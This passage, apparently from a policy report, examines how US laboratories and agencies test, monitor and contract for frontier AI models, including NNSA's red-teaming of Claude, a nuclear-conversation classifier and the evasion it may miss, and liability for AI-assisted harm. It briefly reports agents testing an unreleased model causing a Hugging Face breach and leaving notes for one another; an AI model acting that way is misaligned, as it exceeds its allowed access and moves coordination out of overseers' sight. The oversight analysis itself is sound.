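Los Alamos avoided that kind of dependence by running an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Venado. Under a January 2025 agreement, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on the machine, which uses Nvidia chips. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, share Venado. Los Alamos moved it to a classified network that year, and by August 28 the machine was running the o3 model for national security research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

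The laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. The laboratory's copy may lag behind OpenAI's newest models, but OpenAI cannot easily switch it off from outside, and scientists there can enter secret information without sending it to a company's servers.

Having a copy of the weights could also let government scientists study the model in ways an online customer can't, such as by recording its internal activity as it answers, if their license allows it. It is unclear from the public announcements whether it does, or whether Los Alamos could keep its copy if the agreement ended.

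Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, called Venado a "frontier AI factory" in the Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado*. The phrase overstates Venado's role here, since OpenAI trained the model elsewhere and Venado only runs it. Los Alamos planned another AI machine for 2026, for basic research.

Hosting a machine differs from hosting a model. Oak Ridge's Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer, uses AMD chips. When the Energy Department announced it in October 2025, an official said the companies would supply the equipment and capital, the department would house the machine, and both sides would share the computing power. A chipmaker in such a deal gains computing time, but the laboratory still decides which models its own scientists run.

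### Private data centers on federal land

The Energy Department also owns a great deal of land, some of it with power lines left over from the nuclear weapons program. In July 2025 it chose four sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, and former or current weapons-production sites at Paducah, Kentucky, and Savannah River, South Carolina. Its land at the old uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, is part of the campus OpenAI plans to lease.

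These projects are separate from the laboratories' own work, even where the site shares a laboratory's name. A company that rents land at Oak Ridge does not have to give the scientists there access to its models. The department could ask for access or safety tests in the lease, but its published commitments for Pike County include neither.

### How nuclear experts tested Claude

AI labs need the government most when they test their models for nuclear dangers. Much of the knowledge needed to tell a working weapon design from one that only looks plausible is classified. Without it, a company may be unable to tell whether its model has revealed something important or made something up. A good list of test questions could itself reveal secrets.

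In April 2024 Anthropic gave Claude 3 Sonnet to the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that this was believed to be the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. NNSA staff red-teamed the model by posing as people seeking dangerous help, to see whether its answers could add to nuclear or radiological risks. They have since tested successive versions in their own secure cloud and sent Anthropic feedback, according to an Anthropic official quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*.

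Anthropic has said little about what the testers found. Its August 2025 announcement concerned what came next, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign. Anthropic described how the two sides built it:

1. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it.
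2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA did not have to disclose classified material, and Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations.

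### What 96 percent accuracy means

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These rates imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. With exactly 300, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

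Zero false alarms in about 80 attempts does not rule out a true rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, a test of this size would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing none. The classifier may also have done better on these prompts than it would on new ones, if Anthropic had already used some of them to adjust it.

Small error rates matter because few real conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous. Suppose Claude's users have 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 dangerous ones. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of the harmless conversations and nine or ten of the dangerous ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

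The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic applied it to real users. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic handled these cases with a second step that summarizes several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that they were harmless. This step makes a noisy classifier more usable, but it cannot recover a dangerous conversation that the classifier missed.

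As evidence that the classifier works, Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But their prompts were deliberately alarming. A weapons designer who splits a problem into innocent-looking engineering questions would be harder to catch.

Anthropic introduced the classifier as an experiment that monitored only part of Claude's traffic, and offered to share the approach with other AI labs through an industry group. NNSA helped decide what counts as dangerous, but Anthropic decides how much traffic to check, how to respond to an alarm and whether to keep the classifier running.

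### The break with Anthropic in 2026

Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory were using Claude when President Trump ordered agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The GSA ended the agreement that let agencies get Claude for $1 and removed the company from its purchasing schedule. NNSA issued stop-work orders. A week after Trump's order, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

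The ban was in force for about four weeks before Judge Lin's injunction of March 26. The GSA then put Anthropic back on its schedule, but agencies did not have to restart their projects. It is unclear whether Livermore's staff ever lost access to Claude, or whether NNSA stopped testing and, if so, when it resumed.

The break could have harmed the testing more than the classifier. Anthropic owns the classifier and runs it on its own systems, so it needed no federal permission to keep using it. Without NNSA, though, it could not have checked new models against classified knowledge or obtained new indicators. The public could still use Claude, so if the stop-work orders covered the red-teaming, the government was giving up its knowledge of a model's nuclear risks without reducing them.

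Later publications leave the state of this work uncertain. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model, Anthropic summarizes its findings on catastrophic risk under one heading for chemical and biological weapons and another for the model's autonomy, but none for nuclear weapons.

By October 2026 Anthropic was doing business with civilian agencies again. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, the company committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission on October 8 and announced a 40% discount for government customers on October 27. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* that the discount also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments and should save an estimated $1 billion. Agencies that once paid $1 will now pay a substantial price, which suggests Anthropic no longer needs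 to give Claude away to win them as customers.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic does not stop the company from supplying the Energy Department, but it could complicate work inside the department's laboratories. Livermore and Sandia also do research for the Pentagon, and a team on such a project might have to keep Claude out of anything it delivers, while other teams at the same laboratory use it freely.

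Anthropic could easily afford the pledge of $50 million a year, which is about 0.1% of the $47 billion in annualized revenue it reported in May. The pledge also gives the company a way to rebuild relations with a government that had called it a security risk. In an earlier statement on Genesis, Anthropic named the classifier and the Livermore rollout as past projects and said it hoped to expand its arrangements with the department.

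### Could the laboratories act as an independent check?

The national laboratories have expertise that AI companies cannot freely hire, because weapons designers may share what they know only with people who have the necessary clearance. They also have secure computers on which they can run a model without the company watching. Congress funds their testers, so they would not lose a client over an unfavorable finding, as a private auditor might.

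The national laboratories' staff numbers are a poor guide to how much testing they can do. Livermore has about 10,000 people who may use Claude, but only a small group will understand both weapons physics and how to draw hidden abilities out of a language model, and they have other work. NNSA and Anthropic began building safeguards only after a year of red-teaming, during which Anthropic released Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7.

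The timing of access is another weakness. Anthropic had already released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, a month before NNSA began testing it. Testing after release can improve safeguards, as it did here, but it can't inform the decision to release. NNSA may have had earlier access to some later models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under separate agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to cover testing before release.

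The laboratories' other roles may also make them less willing to find fault. A laboratory that has given a model to its entire staff, or that wants donated computing credits, has some reason to avoid a dispute with the supplier. The testing had a commercial side, since NNSA and Anthropic were also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). This does not mean that the testers were lenient with Claude. A laboratory could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping its testers separate from the managers who buy software.

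Much of what the companies call evaluation is closer to product development. In an account of its work with the Energy Department, OpenAI describes scientists who try its models on problems in their own fields and send "structured feedback" to guide future systems. At one such event, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told laboratory scientists he hoped AI would make them 10 or 100 times more effective. Their feedback can reveal that a model gets its chemistry wrong, but they are not testing whether it can be made to help a terrorist. Los Alamos National Laboratory has done some work of that second kind. It says it collaborated with OpenAI on projects to improve AI safety before the Venado agreement.

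Even with a well-staffed team and early access, NNSA could warn Anthropic that a model is dangerous and refuse to run the model on its own systems, but nothing in the published arrangement would let the agency delay a release or order a fix. Anthropic can stop supplying models, and the president can stop the testing over an unrelated dispute. Because the most important findings are classified, the public would have trouble learning that a warning had been ignored.

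## Who must test, report changes and stop use

Like the National Nuclear Security Administration, other federal testers can warn a lab about a model but have no published power to delay its release. Federal rules leave labs largely free before release but impose binding safety duties on contractors and agencies afterward, even though contractors and agencies usually know less about the model than the lab does.

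| Stage | Who has the duty | Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The lab | Its own safety framework and the White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary under federal law, but California requires the largest labs to publish and follow a framework |
| Release | The lab | Its agreement with CAISI and the White House testing framework of August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Purchase | The contractor | The General Services Administration (GSA) clause | Binding on contracts that contain it |
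| Civilian use | The agency | White House budget office memo M-25-21 | Binding for "high-impact" uses, with waivers |
| Use in weapons | Pentagon officials | Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can amend it |
| Update | The contractor | The GSA clause | Binding on contracts that contain it |

### What labs promise before release

A lab's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities the lab will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add if a model has those abilities. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Each lab sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them.

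California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, made part of this compulsory. The largest developers must publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the labs write these frameworks themselves, and they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

At the federal level, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, a second internal team checks this monitoring, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The auditor has no stated duty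 to tell the government. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

The accord covers training, a stage at which some serious failures have happened. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to agents that were testing an unreleased model in early May. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the agents struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another. A duty that begins shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

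### Federal testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

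The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Labs may supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who bypasses its safeguards. If they find a dangerous ability, they can tell the lab, which decides how to respond.

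CAISI has few resources for this work. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director, hired in April, lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

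In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who helps lead the Genesis Mission, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics worry that the move could let politics influence the center's findings, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Others think it might bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, because officials close to the president can get agencies to listen but may find it harder to publish results that embarrass his industry partners.

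The White House is also setting up its own testing arrangement under an executive order of June 2, 2026, published by the Federal Register (2026). The order makes it government policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on AI security. Officials must design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A lab may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) found the approach close to the Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked, except that the new one is voluntary.

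The White House presented the finished framework to leading companies on August 4 but kept it from the public. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models.

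Labs were reportedly told to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. Testers can then examine something close to the final product, but a lab that has to retrain the model will probably miss its launch date. The lab's own employees may also have limited access to the model during the review. This restriction on internal use would be unusual, but it would last at most 30 days and apply only to models the lab had volunteered.

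Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That description would be accurate if customers start to insist on reviewed models, as smaller labs fear. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public instead. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't judge how much pressure it puts on labs to submit models or accept changes.

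### Two decisions about dangerous abilities

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations, to find and fix flaws in their own software. In a review that June, Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws, but found it unclear whether it had a practical advantage in discovering them. Anthropic therefore had some reason for caution, but it decided this itself, almost two months before Trump's order.

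Anthropic also decided when to lift the restriction. On June 9, eight weeks before the White House framework, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The release included safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw the model until the end of June. The government therefore has some power to take a model off the market, but it did not use a testing agreement in this case.

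In the other case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that unreleased models they were testing had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

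This gave officials time to act. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to newer encryption standards faster. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

None of the federal documents in the table plainly required the companies to report these weaknesses to the government, though the unpublished framework might. The companies may also have agreed with officials on what to say and when. Even if they must report the weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI can still decide for themselves, under the published rules, whether to release the models that found them.

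### What agencies must do before and during use

Agency officials have their own duties when their agency wants to use a model. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which covers civilian and many other federal uses of AI but not national security systems. Under the memo, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Using AI to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit would usually be high-impact, while using it to draft a meeting agenda would not.

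Before starting a high-impact use, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the results, train its staff, ensure a person can intervene, and give people who are harmed a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must stop uses that don't meet the standard, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing.

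The memo applies to each use of a model rather than to the model itself, so the same chatbot can be high-impact in one office and exempt in another. It places no duty on the lab, so an agency that needs the lab's test results for its impact assessment has to get them through a contract.

A separate military rule, Directive 3000.09, requires senior Pentagon officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The weapons need realistic testing, and testers must check them again after significant changes, including changes caused by machine learning. The directive exempts some systems, such as certain human-supervised defenses against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

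The Pentagon is responsible for testing, reporting changes and stopping use. A lab takes on any of these duties only through its contract, as OpenAI did when it accepted a clause on testing. The directive also applies to weapon systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that summarizes intelligence for an officer choosing targets. The 2023 wording may no longer be in force, because Trump's deadline for updating it passed in early September.

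### The GSA clause

GSA has written the most detailed rule on what happens when a vendor changes a model. Its clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19, 2026, though officials could start using it a few weeks earlier. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking is finished.

The contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, increases bias or makes the answers less truthful, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may run automated tests for safety, bias, truthfulness and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor that materially violates the clause must report the violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language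 of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026).

GSA published the first draft of its proposed AI data-safeguarding clause on March 6 and a revised one on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | License for "any lawful Government purpose" | License removed | No such license |
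| Systems covered | AI systems supplied or used under the contract | Language models that process government data | Language models the government is buying that handle its data |
| Duties passed on to | Any company whose AI the contractor provides or uses | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Same term | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
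| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | Same | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a model | Reasonable costs after certain terminations | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

The largest change concerned lawful use. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license for the length of the contract. It would have barred the model from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the vendor to retrain it. A lab would therefore have had to give up contractual limits and probably some adjustable filters, but could have kept refusals trained into the model.

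The draft appeared a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presented that dispute as background to it. The license would have extended the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" to civilian agencies that buy through GSA. The license also fit awkwardly with the rest of the draft, which required vendors to report weaker guardrails while forbidding them to enforce some of their own guardrails.

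GSA had dropped the license by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms. But without the license, an ordinary usage limit, such as a ban on generating malware, is less likely to conflict with the clause, so most of a lab's limits should survive.

### Industry's objections

The June draft drew more than 75 comments, many about who should be responsible for a model that one company builds and another sells. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out that the draft's duties extended to developers and operators that might have no contract with the government. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model might never see government data and could not meet such terms, and that the terms would therefore shut open models out of federal contracts.

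Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, argued that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force a lab to disclose the steps behind an answer. Some companies warned that they might sell to agencies outside GSA instead.

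These complaints about control are reasonable, but a contractor that profits from selling a model can at least ask its supplier for test results and notice of changes. GSA compromised by limiting the passed-on duties to subcontractors that handle government data and exempting fully open models from rules on foreign control. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

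Civil liberties groups were more worried about political pressure. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", and Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticized the Pentagon's terms, responded with "Hallelujah". But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). The vagueness matters more because an agency can suspend a model at any time. This lets the agency stop a dangerous model quickly, but an official could also threaten suspension to get a vendor to change answers the official dislikes.

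### Contracts outside the clause

GSA wrote the clause for its government-wide purchasing programs, including the Federal Supply Schedule, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The clause does not automatically apply when an agency buys a model through its own contract. It does not cover the Pentagon's other transaction agreements with the labs, the Energy Department's memoranda of understanding, or the computing credits that companies donated to the Genesis Mission. The contractor that runs Livermore likely buys its own software, in which case the clause probably does not cover the laboratory's purchase of Claude either.

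Older GSA contracts do not change automatically. The January 2026 memo that set the terms for these deviations, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), lets each contracting officer decide whether to add new clauses to existing contracts. If an officer does, the government must offer the contractor something appropriate in return.

The clause also excludes AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It also excludes systems that are not language models, so an agency buying facial recognition software, for example, would need to negotiate its own terms on updates and suspension.

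### When an assistant becomes less cautious

Suppose a civilian agency runs a helpline for farmers, and its staff use an AI assistant to answer questions about pesticides. The agency orders the assistant from a software company in November 2026, under a GSA contract that contains the new clause. The software company gets the assistant's model from an AI lab.

Two months later the lab replaces the model. The old version told staff to consult a specialist on 90 of 100 risky questions. The new version does so on 60 and answers the other 40. One of its answers recommends mixing two products that give off a toxic gas when combined.

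The lab can most easily notice the change, because it can compare the two versions before releasing the new one. But it may see the change as an improvement, because customers dislike needless refusals and most of the new model's extra answers may be correct. CAISI may have tested the new model for help with chemical weapons, but has no particular reason to test its advice on farm chemicals.

The software company is the contractor, so it has to report the change. In the March draft, the seven-day reporting period began when the contractor identified the change. If the final clause works the same way, the period may never begin for a company that never compares the versions. The company might also argue that the change isn't "material", since the model still refers most risky questions to a specialist.

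Whether the lab has to help depends partly on where the model runs. If the helpline's questions go to the lab's servers, the lab handles government data and the clause can apply to it as a subcontractor. If the software company runs a copy in its own cloud, the lab may never handle that data and may fall outside the definition. GSA answered Nvidia's complaint by tying the duties to the data, but in the second case the lab knows about the change and only the software company has to report it. The software company would need a private agreement with the lab to be sure of learning about the change.

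The agency might also get a FedRAMP notice that the service has a new model, but the notice can arrive after the change and doesn't have to mention that the model is less cautious.

The agency could check for changed answers by asking both versions the same 100 questions, but the GSA clause allows this testing without requiring it. Memo M-25-21 would require monitoring if the helpline counts as high-impact. It probably should, since someone could be poisoned by following bad advice, but a manager might argue that it doesn't because staff, not the model, decide what to tell farmers. If that argument prevails, the change may go unnoticed until an experienced helpline worker who remembers the old answers spots it or a farmer gets hurt.

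Once someone notices a fault, stopping is easier. The agency can suspend the assistant without waiting for the lab to agree that anything is wrong. The software company can restore the old version if the lab still offers it. The helpline worker can ignore an answer and tell a supervisor, but probably can't turn the system off for everyone else. CAISI has no power over the helpline. Other agencies with the same model would keep using it until someone warned them or they found the fault themselves.

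The agency could close much of the gap by requiring in its order that the contractor pass on the lab's test results and keep the old model available while staff test the new one. GSA's March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to provide such an overlap, of 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones.

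## Who answers for harm

If the pesticide helpline's advice poisoned a farmer, the rules on testing and reporting would not determine who pays. The software company that failed to report the new model would have broken its contract with the government, but the farmer is not a party to that contract. The manager who approved the assistant had authority over its use, but federal employees generally can't be sued personally over their official work. The farmer would have to sue the government, the software company or the AI lab, and prove that carelessness or a defective product caused the injury.

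### Suits against the government

People can sue the US government for damages only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 makes the government liable for the careless or wrongful acts of federal employees, to the extent that local law would hold a private person liable. A federal helpline worker who passes on dangerous advice can therefore expose the government to a claim, as a careless mail driver can.

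Congress also wrote exceptions, including the discretionary-function exception, which protects decisions that involve policy judgment, even if officials abused their discretion. Choosing an AI assistant would probably qualify, but skipping a test that a rule plainly requires probably would not, because the official had no choice to make. A binding duty to test can therefore help an injured person in court in a way that a voluntary promise cannot.

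Two other exceptions cover most harm in war. One bars claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime, and the other bars claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court also barred service members from suing the government under the act for service-related injuries. They must rely on military medical care and veterans' benefits.

### Suits against contractors

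Contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity. Their main protection, the government contractor defense, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off Virginia but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded him $725,000. By five votes to four, the justices held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

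1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment met them;
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that officials who choose a military design often trade safety against combat effectiveness, and that the discretionary-function exception protects such choices. He argued that if juries could hold the contractor liable instead, it would raise its prices and the government would pay anyway. In dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that an official's approval might be a "rubber stamp". He also noted that Congress had resisted contractors' years of lobbying for a similar protection.

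Lower courts later built a broader defense on the combatant-activities exception, dismissing claims against contractors who worked under military command in wartime. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, suffered a fractured skull when a Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The justices voted six to three to let Hencely's suit proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorized that failure. A contractor is still protected when the military itself decided on the conduct at issue.

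Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such trials would invite juries to judge military decisions and force commanders to testify about them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could pass a statute to restore the broader protection, limit it to contractors following specific commands, or remove it altogether.

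### Applying the test to a commercial model

*Boyle* fits a custom-built helicopter better than a general-purpose AI model. Scalia gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. In that case, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens, so the manufacturer cannot use the defense. An agency that buys a lab's standard model is in a similar position, because the lab chose the design and the training data, and the contract mostly describes what the model should help with.

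A lab has a stronger defense if officials asked for the feature that caused the harm. Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If officials asked Google to remove a filter that would have caught a mistake, the company could argue that the government made the design choice. OpenAI kept control of its own safeguards, so it would have a harder time blaming the Pentagon for a fault in them.

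It may also be unclear whether a model met its specifications. Koesters and Lemons point out in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that an AI system conforms to its specifications only with some probability. If a contract requires a model to label 95% of buildings correctly in a test and the model scores 97%, it has met the specification but will still mislabel about three of every 100 similar buildings. The lab could say that the Pentagon accepted this risk. An injured person could reply that officials accepted an error rate but never approved the flaw behind a particular error.

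Model updates complicate this further, because the lab has to show that officials approved the version that failed. The lab can probably identify that version on a classified network, but identifying it is harder on a cloud service, where the model can change before the agency knows.

The third condition, the warning, gives suppliers a reason to disclose risks. The labs' 2025 Pentagon agreements require them to forecast the risks of coming models, and a sufficiently specific briefing could count as a warning. Amodei's public warning about autonomous targeting would help Anthropic more than a general notice that AI makes mistakes would. But suppliers have to disclose only the dangers they know about. A lab that never tested its model on old satellite images would have nothing to report, so the condition does little to encourage testing.

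A lab that fails the *Boyle* test loses a defense, but the injured person still has to prove that a defect or carelessness caused the harm.

### A misidentified building

Suppose an AI lab's model runs inside another company's targeting software during a war abroad. The model compares a drone image with old intelligence reports and labels a building as an ammunition depot. An officer approves the target after a brief look. The building has been a clinic for years, and the missile strike injures a local nurse, an American aid worker and an American soldier guarding a convoy outside.

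The American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, had some of the same features. Defense One (2026) reported that the building had once been part of a neighboring military base, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed that a fence had separated the two since 2016 or earlier. Targeting staff use Palantir's Maven system, which takes in some data from language models such as Claude, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

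Accounts of the cause differ. Semafor's sources blamed people who had not updated or checked the intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly named outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. These accounts could all be true, because software can repeat an old error that a person then fails to catch. But anyone suing a lab would have to show how much its model contributed.

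The *Feres* rule bars the soldier from suing the government. A suit against the lab has a better chance since *Hencely*, because working in a war zone no longer gives a contractor blanket protection. The lab would argue that the injury came from the officer's decision to fire, which a court should not review. The soldier would reply that the suit concerns the model's design and the lab's warnings, and that nobody ordered the lab to build a model that relies on outdated records. The lab's argument is stronger than Fluor's was in *Hencely*, because Fluor's failure to supervise a worker involved no decision to attack.

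Getting evidence may be an even bigger obstacle. The prompts, the intelligence reports and the record of what the officer saw would probably be classified. The government can ask a judge to exclude state secrets even from a suit between private parties. Without those records, the soldier might not be able to show that the officer relied on the model.

The foreign-country and combatant-activities exceptions both block a claim by the nurse against the government. The Foreign Claims Act lets the military compensate people abroad for some injuries, but not for combat injuries. The Pentagon can offer a condolence payment without admitting fault, but the nurse cannot demand one.

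The nurse's legal options against the lab narrowed in June 2026. The Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law, lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the plaintiffs said that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped China persecute them for their religious beliefs. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the statute does not allow suits for aiding and abetting, and that courts may not recognize new kinds of claims under it, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*. Koesters and Lemons had seen another possible basis for suing in an appeals court ruling on conspiracy between the contractor CACI and its military customer, but *Cisco* makes that doubtful.

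The nurse could still sue the lab for ordinary negligence, possibly under the law of the country where the missile landed, and would face the same dispute over the officer's decision. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims against the makers of the weapon system on a US warship that had shot down an Iranian airliner. *Hencely* weakens some of the broad reasoning in such cases, but the military still makes the decision to fire.

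*The aid worker.* American citizenship does little to help the aid worker's claim against the government. The exceptions in the Tort Claims Act apply to citizens too, and the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow constitutional claims for damages in national security cases. The building's location matters more than citizenship. If it were in the United States, the foreign-country exception would not apply, and the government might be liable if the officer had broken a mandatory rule on checking targets. The aid worker's claim against the lab is much the same as the soldier's.

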